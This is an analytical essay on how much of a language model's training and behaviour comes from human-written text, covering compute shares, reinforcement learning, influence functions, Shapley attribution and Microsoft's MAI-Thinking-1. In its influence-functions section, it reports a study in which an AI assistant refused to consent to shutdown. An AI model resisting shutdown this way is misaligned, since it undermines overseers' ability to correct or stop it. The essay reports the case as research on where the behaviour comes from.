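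Cursor's Composer 2, released in March 2026, started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. About a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from that base, according to a Cursor vice president quoted in The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Composer 2.5 followed in May on the same base, and Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85% of its compute to "additional training and RL". If Cursor counted the base's compute the same way both times, Cursor's own contribution grew from about 3 to 5.7 times the base's compute.

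Both figures include continued pretraining as well as RL. Before RL, Cursor continues pretraining on a large body of text that is mostly code, and people presumably wrote much of that code. Cursor does not separate the two stages, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 75% or the 85% was RL.

Cursor's shares are also high partly because someone else paid for the pretraining. A company that starts from a free base model can spend its whole budget on later training. The Decoder's *Cursor announces its own AI model, a new Git platform* reported that Cursor was training its first model from scratch, with ten to twenty times the compute of its earlier ones. If much of that compute goes to pretraining, Cursor's RL share will fall even if it does more RL than ever.

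### Compute outside the final run

All of these figures cover the training of released models. Denain and Wu compared the cost of such final training runs with three companies' total spending on research and development (R&D) compute, which included experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models.

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
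| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP used to train each company's released models and converted them to dollars using the utilization and rental prices above. The result for MiniMax depends heavily on a video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share for MiniMax falls to about 12%. Final runs probably took a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently.

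The Commission leaves out compute that improves a model only through lessons that people learn from it. Leaving it out of the denominator seems right for the human share too, because such experiments don't change the released model's parameters, even though they helped determine its recipe. Outsiders also don't know what the experiments were. A test of a new pretraining mix is imitation and a test of a new reward is RL, but the accounts list both as R&D. If companies reported experiments by type, they would still be worth watching, because a developer that planned to move toward RL would probably shift its experiments first.

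### Reinforcement learning on human text

A rising RL share does not always mean that a developer is relying less on human text. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that rewards the model for predicting existing documents.

The method picks a position in a document and has the model write several short chains of reasoning about what comes next. For each one, it checks how much probability the model gives to the token that really follows, and compares this with the probability from a slowly updated copy of the model that does no reasoning. The reward is the difference between the logarithms:

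r = log p(next token | earlier text, reasoning) − log p̄(next token | earlier text)

Suppose a textbook says that 12 boxes of 15 pencils hold 180 pencils, and the method stops just before "180". If the copy gives "180" a probability of 10%, and the model gives it 40% after working out the multiplication, the reward is log 4, or about 1.39. If the reasoning goes wrong and the model's probability drops to 5%, the reward is about −0.69. Training then makes chains of reasoning with above-average rewards for their group more likely and the others less likely. It updates the model only through the reasoning tokens, with no ordinary next-token prediction on the document.

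Measured by compute, this stage is all RL, and the model wrote every token it trains on. Yet if a person wrote the document, that person's next word determines which reasoning the training reinforces, so the model is still learning to predict human text. The human share by compute would then be close to zero for a stage that depends on human writing throughout. The documents need not be written by people, however. Hatamizadeh and colleagues used academic papers, mathematics textbooks and web pages, but also collections of worked reasoning, which models can write too.

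The RLP results also bear on the value of a FLOP. Using a billion tokens of input text, RLP raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score on mathematics and science tests from 30.3 to 36.0. Continued pretraining on the same tokens raised it only to 30.9. RLP used more compute in that comparison because it generates reasoning, but ordinary pretraining still did worse with 35 times as much data to equalize the FLOPs. With a 12-billion-parameter model, RLP raised the average from 42.8 to 61.3, although the score on one set of competition problems fell from 71 to 57. The models tested had already been through extensive pretraining, so RLP may help much less at the start of pretraining.

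### The European one-third rule

The Commission has also used a compute share to decide when a company that modifies another's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the new version. Under its guidelines, this happens if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original, which is more than a quarter of the combined total. The company then has to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the data it used. If it can't find out or estimate how much compute the original took, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other.

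The Commission chose a relative limit because training on a given amount of data takes more compute with a larger model, so a company with a big enough model could exceed a fixed limit using a small dataset. It set a limit because it expects training beyond that point to change a model significantly. The guidelines cite no experiment to support the one-third figure. They are not binding, and the Commission describes compute as an indicative criterion.

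In July 2025 the Commission thought few modifications would reach the limit and called the rule mainly forward-looking. By Cursor's figures, Composer 1.5 reached more than three times the limit seven months later, Composer 2 about nine times and Composer 2.5 about seventeen times.

The counting rule can decide whether a smaller modification exceeds the limit. Suppose another company takes the invented model after pretraining, which used 60N trillion FLOP, and trains it on 3 trillion rollout tokens. The gradient updates take 18N trillion FLOP, or 30% of the pretraining compute, which is under the limit. Counting the 6N trillion FLOP used to generate the rollouts raises the total to 40% and puts the modification over the limit. The Commission does not say whether generating a rollout contributes "directly" to an update.

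The rule can't be used here as it stands, because it ignores what kind of training the modifier did. A company that continued pretraining only on novels would cross the threshold as easily as one that did only RL.

### Spending and learning

Critics of compute as a measure object that it records how much computation a developer used, not what the model learned. A discarded rollout takes as much compute to generate as a useful one. A model may also learn less from a FLOP of RL than from a FLOP of pretraining, as Ord argues. The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities.

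Better engineering can also change the share without changing the result. xAI says it made the training behind Grok 4 six times more compute-efficient. Suppose RL took as much compute as pretraining, and all of this gain was in RL. With the old methods, the same RL would have taken six times as much compute, and its share would have been 86% instead of 50%, though the model would have come out about the same.

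Pretraining compute has a similar problem when a developer repeats the same documents many times. Discounting only RL compute would therefore be unfair, and one would need to measure learning in both stages.

How damaging this is depends on what the human share is used for. Compute is a poor guide to whether a model still has a human-like character, because a developer can use a great deal of it on RL without changing the model much. It is a better guide to which way developers are heading, since how they allocate compute is close to what one wants to know and may well change before the models do.

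### What compute indicates for 2026

Training after the base model took 0.2% of the chip-hours for DeepSeek-V3 in 2024 and, by Cursor's account, 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5 in 2026. The two companies have different businesses and may have counted in different units, and Cursor's figure includes continued pretraining, but the gap is too large for these differences to explain. The share also rose across Cursor's three Composer models. The token figures for pretraining showed no trend.

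There is much less evidence about general-purpose models from the leading companies. OpenAI and xAI both reported roughly tenfold increases in RL compute during 2025, but neither announcement included a total for comparison. RL may well take more compute than pretraining in some of their models now, but these announcements don't establish that.

Cursor has not separated RL from continued pretraining or said whether its percentages refer to FLOP, chip-hours or money. None of these announcements gives the number of rollout tokens the model generated, the number the developer trained on, or the utilization during generation. An outsider could estimate the RL share of FLOP with simple arithmetic from the two token counts, the size of the model and the length of its pretraining.

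## Counting influence on behavior

Tokens and compute measure what goes into a model, but the human share is meant to indicate whether the finished model still reasons, errs and behaves in ways it picked up from people. On that view, it should be the part of the model's behavior that human text explains. Few people have proposed the measure in those words, but the reasons for wanting a human share support it more directly than they support any count of inputs.

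Counting influence would also avoid some problems with the other counts. Repeated documents and discarded rollouts count for little if they barely change the model, and an auditor doesn't have to correct for how much a model learns from each FLOP. Influence can also vary by behavior, so an auditor could find that a model's jokes come from people and its debugging habits from RL. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026), a position paper on tracing behavior to training examples, likewise concludes that the distinctive use of such tracing is explanation.

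### Retraining without part of the data

Retraining the invented model without RL, to see whether it still reran its tests, was a measurement of counterfactual influence. (Adding a small dataset and watching what changes is the same test in reverse.) Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *From Behavior to Provenance*, define the influence of a set of examples S in roughly this form:

τ(S) = E[B(model trained on everything) − B(model trained without S)]

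B is a number that measures the behavior, such as the percentage of bugs the model fixes. E is the average over training runs with different random seeds. The average matters because chance alone can change a behavior a great deal. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) taught a small model to answer one nonsense word with another, using a little fine-tuning and then RL. Three runs with identical settings produced models that did so on 100%, 40% and 70% of test prompts. A researcher who compared only two runs could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the data. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) accounts for this randomness by defining influence as a change in the whole distribution of models that training might produce.

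Someone also has to decide what replaces the removed text. If the developer of the invented model removes its 9 trillion tokens of human text, the new pretraining run could stop after the remaining trillion tokens or go over them ten times. Bouadi and colleagues kept the number of updates constant so that the new model couldn't do worse merely because it had trained for less time. Both choices are defensible, and they could give quite different human shares.

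### Influence functions

Retraining a frontier model for every question about its behavior would cost far too much. An influence function estimates the result from gradients of the finished model instead. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the standard formula for the influence of a training example z on a behavior f:

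influence of z on f = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

θ stands for the model's parameters, and f is usually the log-probability the model gives to a particular answer. The gradient ∇f(θ) lists the rate at which f changes with each parameter. L(z, θ) is the model's loss on the example z, which measures how badly the model predicts it, and ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of that loss. The Hessian H is a matrix of second derivatives describing how sharply the average training loss curves as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, makes the estimated change small in directions where moving the parameters would worsen the model's predictions on other examples. The formula has a minus sign because training moves parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. The raised T means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

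For example, suppose a model has one parameter, θ, which is the number it predicts. Its loss on an example with value x is ½(θ − x)², and its 99 training examples average 10. Training then sets θ to 10, and H is 1. For a new example with value 20, the gradient of the loss is 10 − 20 = −10, so its influence on θ is 10. Dividing that by 99, the number of training examples, gives a predicted increase in θ of 0.101 if the new example is added. Retraining on all 100 examples raises θ by exactly 0.1.

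Influence is much harder to estimate for language models. The Hessian of a model with 52 billion parameters has about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, and the formula strictly applies only at a minimum of the loss, which developers stop training before reaching. Grosse and colleagues handled the size with EK-FAC, an approximation that treats the layers of the network as independent. To account for the unfinished training, they instead estimated how the model would respond to extra weight on the example while a penalty keeps it close to its present parameters and predictions. They expect this to miss cases in which training reorganizes the model internally, and such cases may matter a good deal if the removed data is most of what people wrote.

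### Influence in large models

Grosse and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, studied models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters and searched at least 10 million training sequences in most of their experiments. In one case, an AI assistant had refused to consent to being shut down, saying that it enjoyed living and learning. For the largest model, the training text that most influenced this answer was a science fiction story in which Hal, a spaceship's computer, pleads with the crew to stay. The second most influential was a story about a man nearly dying of thirst in a desert. For the smallest model, the top texts only shared phrases such as "continue existing" with the assistant's answer.

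The researchers conclude that this kind of role-playing comes mainly from imitating similar behavior in the training data. This is the sort of evidence that would support the persona account, because it traces an unsettling answer to stories that people wrote. However, the answer came from a fine-tuned assistant, and the researchers calculated influence only for the pretrained model, so they could not determine how much of the answer came from fine-tuning.

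Influence was also spread widely. For a 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the question. An influence of 1 means one more copy of a sequence would multiply the probability of the whole answer by about 2.7. Values above 0.1 were rare.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) ranked 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on the answers two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, gave to 80 questions. Half the questions were about facts, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and half tested reasoning with simple mathematics, such as (7 − 4) × 7. The answers to the factual questions appeared in the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, while the answers to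 the mathematical questions almost never appeared there.

For math questions, the most influential documents often showed how to solve that type of problem, in a formula or in code. A document that influenced one question about the slope of a line usually influenced other slope questions in a similar way. Each document also had less influence than it did for factual questions. People's writing can therefore account for a model's reasoning even when no document resembles the output, so a search for matching text would badly underestimate the human share.

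Neither study was designed to compare human-written with machine-written text. In principle, a developer with good records could label every document as one or the other and add up the influence of each group. One obstacle is the amount of computation required. Ruis and colleagues estimated that ranking an entire pretraining set for a single question would take about as much computation as pretraining itself, so they used a sample.

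### Turning influence into a share

A more basic reason for doubt is that the influences of all the training examples add up to zero when the average loss is at its minimum, which leaves no total to divide. At that point the examples' gradients add up to zero, because otherwise another step could lower the loss further, and the influence of each example is a fixed multiple of its gradient. Training of real language models stops short of the minimum, so the sum won't be exactly zero, but what remains depends on when training happened to stop.

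One can instead count only the positive influences. Grosse and colleagues did this for their figures on the top 1%, and they call the result "a very crude measure". Suppose human documents raise the log-probability of an answer by 10 in total and lower it by 8, while synthetic documents raise it by 2. The human share is then 83% of the positive influence but 50% of the net influence.

Adding up the influence of single examples also fails to predict the effect of removing a whole source. If the one-parameter model from earlier is trained on 90 human examples of value 20 and 10 synthetic ones of value 0, training sets θ to 18. The formula predicts that removing one human example lowers θ by 0.02, so removing all 90 should lower it by 1.8, but θ actually falls by 18, to zero. Influence functions are built for small changes to the training data, and removing all the human text is a very large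 change.

Retraining the model without each source in turn avoids that error, but the effects can still add up to twice the rate of the behavior, as they did for the invented model's habit of rerunning tests. Suppose a model shows some behavior 90% of the time if its training included both human pretraining and RL, and never otherwise. Removing either source lowers the rate by 90 percentage points, so the two effects add up to 180 points.

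The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a group among its members, solves this problem of adding up. One adds the sources one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each source contributes when it arrives. With human text H and a second source R, and with v standing for the rate of the behavior, the credit for human text is

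½[v(H) − v(nothing)] + ½[v(H and R) − v(R)]

When the behavior needs both sources, this credit is ½(0 − 0) + ½(90 − 0) = 45. The calculation for RL is the same, so each source gets 45 points and the credits sum to 90.

Now suppose the two sources are redundant. A set of human textbooks and a set of synthetic ones cover the same facts, and the model answers 90% of questions correctly with either set or with both. Removing either set alone doesn't change accuracy, but removing both lowers it by 90 points. The Shapley value again gives each source 45 points.

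| | Both sources needed | Either source enough |
|---|---|---|
| Behavior with neither source | 0% | 0% |
| Behavior with human text only | 0% | 90% |
| Behavior with the other source only | 0% | 90% |
| Behavior with both | 90% | 90% |
| Loss from removing each source alone | 90 points | 0 points |
| Sum of those two losses | 180 points | 0 points |
| Shapley credit for each source | 45 points | 45 points |

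Unlike removal effects, Shapley shares always add up to the whole. But here the human share is 50% in two opposite situations. Dropping the human text would destroy the behavior in one and leave it intact in the other, a difference that matters to anyone watching for a departure from imitation. The four rates of behavior at the top of the table are more informative than the share computed from them.

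Shapley shares also depend on how we divide the data, even when the model is the same. If we split the human text into prose and code, and the behavior needs both as well as RL, each of the three sources gets 30 points, so the human share rises from 50% to 67%. Splitting RL into mathematics and coding tasks instead would lower the human share to 33%.

The human share also depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose the behavior occurs 1% of the time without human text, with or without RL, 10% of the time with human text alone, and 90% of the time with both. The human share of the increase is 55% when measured in percentage points and 76% when measured in log-probability, which influence functions normally use.

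The result in the redundant case depends on where the synthetic textbooks came from. If a model made them by rephrasing the human ones, a developer who had never collected the originals would have had neither set. Removing the human textbooks before the rephrasing lowers the score by 90 points, whereas removing them afterward does not lower it. The dispute over who wrote a paraphrase therefore becomes a question of how early in the process to remove the human text.

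### Checking the estimates by retraining

Even for a single behavior, an influence function is useful only if its estimates are roughly right. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested this with small GPT-2-style models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens. They chose a grammatical pattern or a fact, then trained one model with the sentences that contained it and another without them. For cases that only the first model had learned, they checked whether influence functions picked out those sentences.

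The share of the ten top-ranked sentences that contained the right pattern varied widely. It was as high as 86% for sentences like "There are few cars", but 30% for reflexives such as "himself", which an ordinary keyword search found every time. For facts it was at most 35%. Many of the sentences without the right pattern were still relevant. For example, one would expect "the boy hurt his knee" to help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". For facts, though, about two-thirds of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things involved, such as Paris without France.

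The same experiment suggests that redundancy is common in practice. Of 601 facts with enough support in the main training set, the full model learned 18.8%, or about 113. A model trained without the supporting sentences failed to learn only 52 of those. In a second test on Wikipedia, the loss was 261 of roughly 660. In each test, the model still learned more than half the facts, so the removed sentences had no measurable influence on them. It may have learned some of these because the filter missed a few mentions, or guessed them from related text. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model with only one random seed, so chance may also have affected the results.

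Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, had better results. They studied 15 grammatical phenomena in five models of about 67 million parameters. For each phenomenon, they set aside the sentences that directly illustrated it, ranked the rest by influence, and retrained without the top 60,000, about 2.5% of the training set. Accuracy always fell further than when they removed random sentences of similar length and word frequency, by a median of about 12 percentage points. In the five cases where they could compare the two, it also fell further than when they removed 60,000 direct illustrations. This is good evidence that influence functions can find important text that nobody would have thought to look for.

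The evidence is weaker for larger models at the fine-tuning stage. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the fine-tuning examples that taught four open models, with 1 to 7 billion parameters, to admit when a question has no answer. One highly ranked example paired a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal on the grounds that she is fictional. The researchers then deleted the top examples, doubled their weight, or rewrote their responses, changing 2.5% of the data each time.

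Deleting or doubling examples had weak and inconsistent effects on the behavior, sometimes opposite to what the influence scores predicted. Rewriting the responses had large effects in both directions, generally larger than rewriting random examples. The scores had found places where different text would change the model, which is useful for steering it. But measuring the human share by influence requires knowing the effect of deletion, which the scores did not reliably predict. Deletion may have had weak effects because the models could learn from many other examples when to abstain, or already knew from pretraining.

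Another difficulty is that the influence of individual examples can be a poor guide to the influence of a group. In *Effective Synthetic Data Curation Requires Group-Level Signals*, Jiao and Xiong (2026) assembled groups of synthetic texts that covered different mixtures of topics but had nearly the same average influence when each text was measured separately. They then trained a model with and without each group. The groups' effects varied far more than would be expected from the individual scores. In pretraining, choosing groups by their measured group effect improved a 400-million-parameter model's free-form writing and answering by 16.9% over its starting point, compared with 6.3% for choosing by individual scores and 4.7% for choosing at random.

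They found the same in RL with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. With groups of 128 problems, choosing by individual scores gave a lower average result (33.5) than choosing at random (34.2), while choosing by group effect gave 35.2. All human text is a far larger group, so there is little reason to expect its influence to equal the sum of its documents' influences.

The measured human share would also depend on the method used to estimate influence. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods of ranking training examples, which used gradients, the model's internal states, the similarity of text embeddings or shared words. Rankings agreed moderately well between methods of the same kind but little between methods of different kinds, where agreement also varied by task. Two auditors using different methods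 could therefore report different human shares for the same model, even if neither made a mistake.

### Where data came from and what it caused

A label such as "human-written" records a document's origin, which isn't necessarily the cause of what the document resembles. Bouadi and colleagues tested origin and cause separately. They trained a small model that makes predictions from tables of data on 5,000 synthetic tasks. The program that generated the tasks recorded how it made each one, including whether it contained a shortcut, a misleading clue that happens to go along with the right answer.

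Removing the 5% of tasks with the highest estimated influence and retraining lowered the model's score on real data by 0.013, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing a random 5% lowered it by 0.002. Tasks with the same origin could also differ greatly in effect. Among the shortcut tasks, removing the most influential ones changed the relevant behavior by 0.043, while removing random ones changed it by 0.016.

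A method can also be better at identifying origins but worse at identifying causes. TracIn multiplies the gradients of a training example and a test example at several points in training and adds up the results. Shortcut tasks appeared among its top examples at 1.81 times their normal frequency, compared with 1.60 for the influence function, yet removing the tasks TracIn chose had less effect. An auditor who judged the two methods by whether their top examples looked right would have preferred TracIn, even though it was worse at identifying causes.

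These are small effects in a small model that does not handle language, but the distinction also applies to language models. A token share counts where tokens came from, so it could be exact without showing which behaviors the human text caused. Influence estimates for entire categories of origin were slightly more stable across runs than estimates for individual tasks, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to study human text as a whole.

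### Influence through several stages of training

The standard formula assumes that training minimizes one loss on one fixed dataset, but current models go through several stages, each with its own data and objective. Ruis and colleagues had to deal with this because they put their questions to fine-tuned models but studied documents from pretraining. They took one gradient from the fine-tuned model and the other from the base model, in effect assuming that fine-tuning does not change a pretraining document's contribution.

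Later training can erase what a pretraining document taught in one respect and leave it nearly intact in another. Each step of training moves the parameters by the learning rate η times the gradient. Suppose the document moved the model slightly in some direction, and the loss in a later stage has curvature h in that direction. Each later step then multiplies the displacement by (1 − ηh), so about e^(−ηhK) of it remains after K steps. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and 10,000 steps, 37% of the displacement remains if the curvature is 1, and 99% remains if it is 0.01.

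Unrolling follows a displacement through every training step. It doesn't require training to reach a minimum, and it can continue from one stage to the next. But it takes a great deal of computation, and *Training Data Attribution (TDA)* (2025), a survey of the field, judges it impractical for large language models. In 2024, Bae and colleagues proposed SOURCE, a version that needs less computation. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that SOURCE divides the training run into a few segments and treats the curvature and gradients as constant within each. A segment can end where a stage of training ends. Sindlinger and colleagues left SOURCE out of their comparison because it does not scale well to large numbers of questions, and measuring the human share for a whole model would require a great many.

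*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends influence functions to several stages of training, using the same EK-FAC approximation as Grosse and colleagues.

A single total can still mislead when influence changes during training. According to *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), a training example can help with a behavior at one stage and hinder it at another, and the two contributions may cancel when added up. For example, human forum posts might first teach a model to argue and later make it harder to train the model to be polite. A total near zero would then suggest that the posts had hardly mattered. The paper recommends reporting influence stage by stage.

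### Attribution in reinforcement learning

Every method so far treats the training data as fixed. In RL the model generates its own data, so removing a document from pretraining changes the rollouts the model later trains on. Suppose a model solves a hard problem on 2% of attempts before RL, and the developer has it make attempts in groups of eight. About 15% of these groups contain a success, and only those groups provide anything to reinforce. If removing some human textbooks cuts the success rate to 0.2%, only 1.6% of groups contain a success. RL then reinforces the solution about a ninth as often, and the model may never learn it.

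An estimate that holds the rollouts fixed would attribute the final skill to the successful rollouts and none of it to the textbooks that made them possible. A full estimate has to trace the human text's influence both through the parameters and through the data that the parameters generate.

Most work on RL aims more narrowly to find the rollouts from which a model learned a behavior. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) applies attribution methods such as TracIn to choose better rollouts for post-training. Another approach, which Nautiyal attributes to Hu and colleagues (2025), covers only a recent batch of rollouts. *RL-IF* (2026) aims to track "non-local" influence, which presumably includes the effects of earlier batches.

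Nautiyal tested several methods on a behavior with a known cause. In the first 200 of 1,000 RL steps, selected rollouts earned a bonus for containing the nonsense word "QZXBT", so those were the rollouts the methods should identify. In an earlier, very similar setup, retraining without the rewarded rollouts lowered the rate of the behavior by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect.

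The attribution methods found the rewarded rollouts at more than four times the rate of chance, but ranking the training steps by gradient size, which uses no information about the behavior, did about as well and beat the best method in two of the three runs. This form of RL learns from differences between attempts in the same group, and the bonus created those differences. A large gradient therefore indicated that the model had learned something at that step, but not what it had learned.

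The methods did worse at picking out individual rollouts. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the main method scored 0.49, 0.62 and 0.63 in the three runs. When Nautiyal generated new rollouts from the model that had scored 0.62, the score dropped to 0.53. The gradient of the nonsense word alone was more promising, as it pointed in the expected direction in all three runs. One researcher ran this test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but the task was designed to be easy, with a single odd word and a concentrated cause. A habit such as rerunning tests before reporting success would probably have many more causes and be harder to trace.

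A developer can measure one part of the counterfactual without an attribution method by comparing the model just before RL with the model just after it. The difference is the influence of RL on a model already trained on human text.

For a habit such as rerunning tests, RL without any human text would almost certainly achieve nothing, so the Shapley share of human text can't fall below 50% when the two are the only sources. If the behavior occurs 10% of the time before RL and 90% after it, human text gets 50 of the 90 points, or 56%. If it never occurred before RL, human text would still get 45 points, or half. The Shapley share is therefore not much use for tracking the human share as developers add more RL. The difference in how often the behavior occurs before and after RL has no such floor, and a developer could publish it for a fixed list of behaviors with each new model.

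## One model measured several ways: Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from June 2026, describes how the company trained a reasoning model of the same name. It gives enough numbers to work out the model's human share by tokens and, with some assumptions, by compute. Most of the dispute over paraphrases doesn't apply to this model, because Microsoft kept synthetic text out of the base model's training data and did not distill from other companies' models.

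MAI-Thinking-1 has about a trillion parameters but uses 34.7 billion of them for each token, so N is 34.7 billion in the compute calculations.

### Human text chosen by models

Microsoft pretrained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens of web pages, code, books, papers and news, then mid-trained it on 3.55 trillion more from the same collection. Microsoft did not have a language model write or rephrase any of this text. If we credit text to whoever wrote the words, the human share is close to 100%, compared with about 87% for Laguna XS.2.

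The human share is unlikely to be exactly 100%, because ordinary websites and code now contain machine writing. Microsoft AI scored web pages with its own detector of AI-written text, searched by hand for sites with a lot of it, and removed them. It doesn't report how often the detector is wrong, and a few machine-written pages on mostly human sites could have remained. But general web text makes up only 15% of the mix, so even if a sixth of it were machine-written, the human share would fall by less than 3 percentage points.

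Code matters more because it makes up 55% of the mix. The GitHub data runs to June 2025, when many programmers were already using AI assistants. The filters Microsoft AI lists for this data catch files that software tools generate automatically, but they would probably miss code that an assistant wrote in an ordinary file. If assistants wrote a tenth of the code, the human share would be about 95%. *Microsoft strikes out on its own* points out that Microsoft has not disclosed the full list of datasets and providers, so outsiders can't check.

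Models also played a large part in choosing the text. Microsoft's own crawl began with about 1.2 trillion pages, and filtering and deduplication left 73 billion in English. For general web pages, a model then rated qualities such as educational value and factual accuracy, and Microsoft dropped the lowest-rated 70%. Further rules left 4.6 billion English pages. A language model went through each science page section by section, and could keep or delete a section but not add anything. Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, judged the programming pages.

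People wrote every word that was left, so a count of authorship does not reflect all this selection. A count of influence would, because a different judge would have produced a different base model from the same human writing.

The developer also repeated some sources and used only part of others:

| Source | Unique tokens (trillions) | Tokens trained on (trillions) | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|
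| Code | 7.4 | 16.4 | 2.22 |
| Science and engineering | 2.2 | 4.7 | 2.17 |
| Math | 0.3 | 1.6 | 5.28 |
| Books and journals | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.65 |
| Other PDFs | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.53 |
| General web text | 8.1 | 4.5 | 0.55 |
| Other multilingual text | 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Total | 29.2 | 30.0 | 1.03 |

The model repeated some sources and saw only part of others, even though the overall average was 1.03 passes. Math makes up 1% of the unique tokens but 5% of the tokens the model trained on. Adding up the most the model could have seen of each source shows that its 30 trillion pretraining tokens came from at most about 17 trillion different ones. All of them count as human, so repetition doesn't change the human share here, but it does mean the model learned more from people who write math and code.

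That matters for the persona account, which depends on text that reveals what people are like. General web pages, books, PDFs and multilingual text supply about 24% of this model's pretraining tokens. In mid-training, code, science and math make up 90% of the mix. The code data includes programmers' discussions on GitHub, but a model can evidently have a human share near 100% without training mostly on text about people.

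### Problems, attempts and graders

When RL began, the model had never trained on another model's reasoning. Microsoft started it with a short prompt, taken from the work on DeepSeek-R1, that describes an assistant thinking a problem through before answering. The model then learned from its own attempts at three broad kinds of task.

The first was science, mathematics and competitive programming. Microsoft AI collected more than 5 million problems from textbooks, academic PDFs, forums, competition archives and vendors. People wrote most of the originals, but models located the questions in the documents, matched them with answers and estimated how hard they were. A third of the problems began as proofs and about a tenth as multiple-choice questions, and Microsoft AI had models turn most of these into questions with one checkable answer. Models may therefore have written some of the wording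 in up to 44% of the problems. Another 160,000 problems, each with a set of test cases, came from competitive programming.

The second kind was agentic work, in which the model uses tools over many steps. For software tasks, the developer began with 102 million GitHub pull requests, which are proposed code changes. About 4.87 million of these had been merged and came with tests and a linked report of the problem. An agent then tried to build a working copy of each project. After several rounds of checks, 265,617 tasks from 94,044 projects remained. Some of the original problem statements were as vague as "fix things", so an agent rewrote the poor ones to match what the tests required. For other tools, such as travel booking systems, a pipeline of models generated more than 130,000 tasks in over 150 simulated environments. People supplied little more than plain-English descriptions of the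 environments.

The third kind was helpfulness and safety, with prompts from expert writers, red-teamers, users' conversations with Microsoft's Copilot and models.

For each problem the model first made 16 attempts, and the developer dropped the problem unless between 5% and 80% of them succeeded. The model then made 128 more, which the developer used only if between 10% and 80% succeeded. Training compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

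advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) / group's standard deviation

If 32 of 128 attempts earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Training raises the probability of the tokens in the successes and lowers it for those in the failures, within limits on the size of each update.

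The amount of human judgment in the grading varied by task. For mathematics, Microsoft used either a program that checks whether two expressions are equal or a model as judge. For software, it ran tests written mostly by the project's programmers. For helpfulness, it combined rules and AI judges with a reward model trained only on human annotators' preferences. A person's contribution to a single rollout might therefore be a bug report, a test file or a set of old ratings.

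### Three specialists and one student

Microsoft trained three specialist models, each for a different kind of task, and then fine-tuned a single model to reproduce their responses. A final, lighter round of RL improved safety and style and reduced unnecessary refusals.

Microsoft used the same technique, which it calls self-distillation, within the specialists' training. It took about a million successful rollouts from an RL run, trained a mid-trained base model to predict them, and restarted RL from the resulting model. This let Microsoft recover when a run became unstable and collapsed, and carry progress over to a newer base model.

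Self-distillation makes it hard to say how much RL the released model has had. If the final fine-tuning also began from the mid-trained base, as the description suggests, the released parameters never went through the specialists' RL. Classified by training method, the model learned nearly everything by imitation and then had some light RL, but Byrnes would count what it learned from the specialists as RL. Some of the progress began on earlier base models, so a complete count of RL compute would include runs on models that the developer later abandoned.

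Bouchard's *What Did Microsoft's MAI Model Actually Train On?* also points out that Microsoft's claim about synthetic data covers only pretraining. Microsoft's catalog entry, *MAI Thinking 1*, openly describes post-training as RL combined with fine-tuning on "model-generated completions". The company objects to learning from other companies' models because, as Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* argues, an imitator remains tied to its teacher's design choices. When the teachers are Microsoft's own specialists, the model is at least tied to design choices that Microsoft made.

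The mix for the final fine-tuning shows how much the unit of counting can matter within a single dataset:

| Capability | Share of samples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Science, math and competitive programming | 56% | 89% |
| Agentic tasks | 11% | 9% |
| Helpfulness and safety | 33% | 2% |

Dividing one column by the other shows that the average sample in the first row is about 26 times as long as one in the last. A refusal may take a paragraph, while a hard mathematics problem can take tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning. Helpfulness and safety therefore make up a third of this stage by samples but very little of it by tokens.

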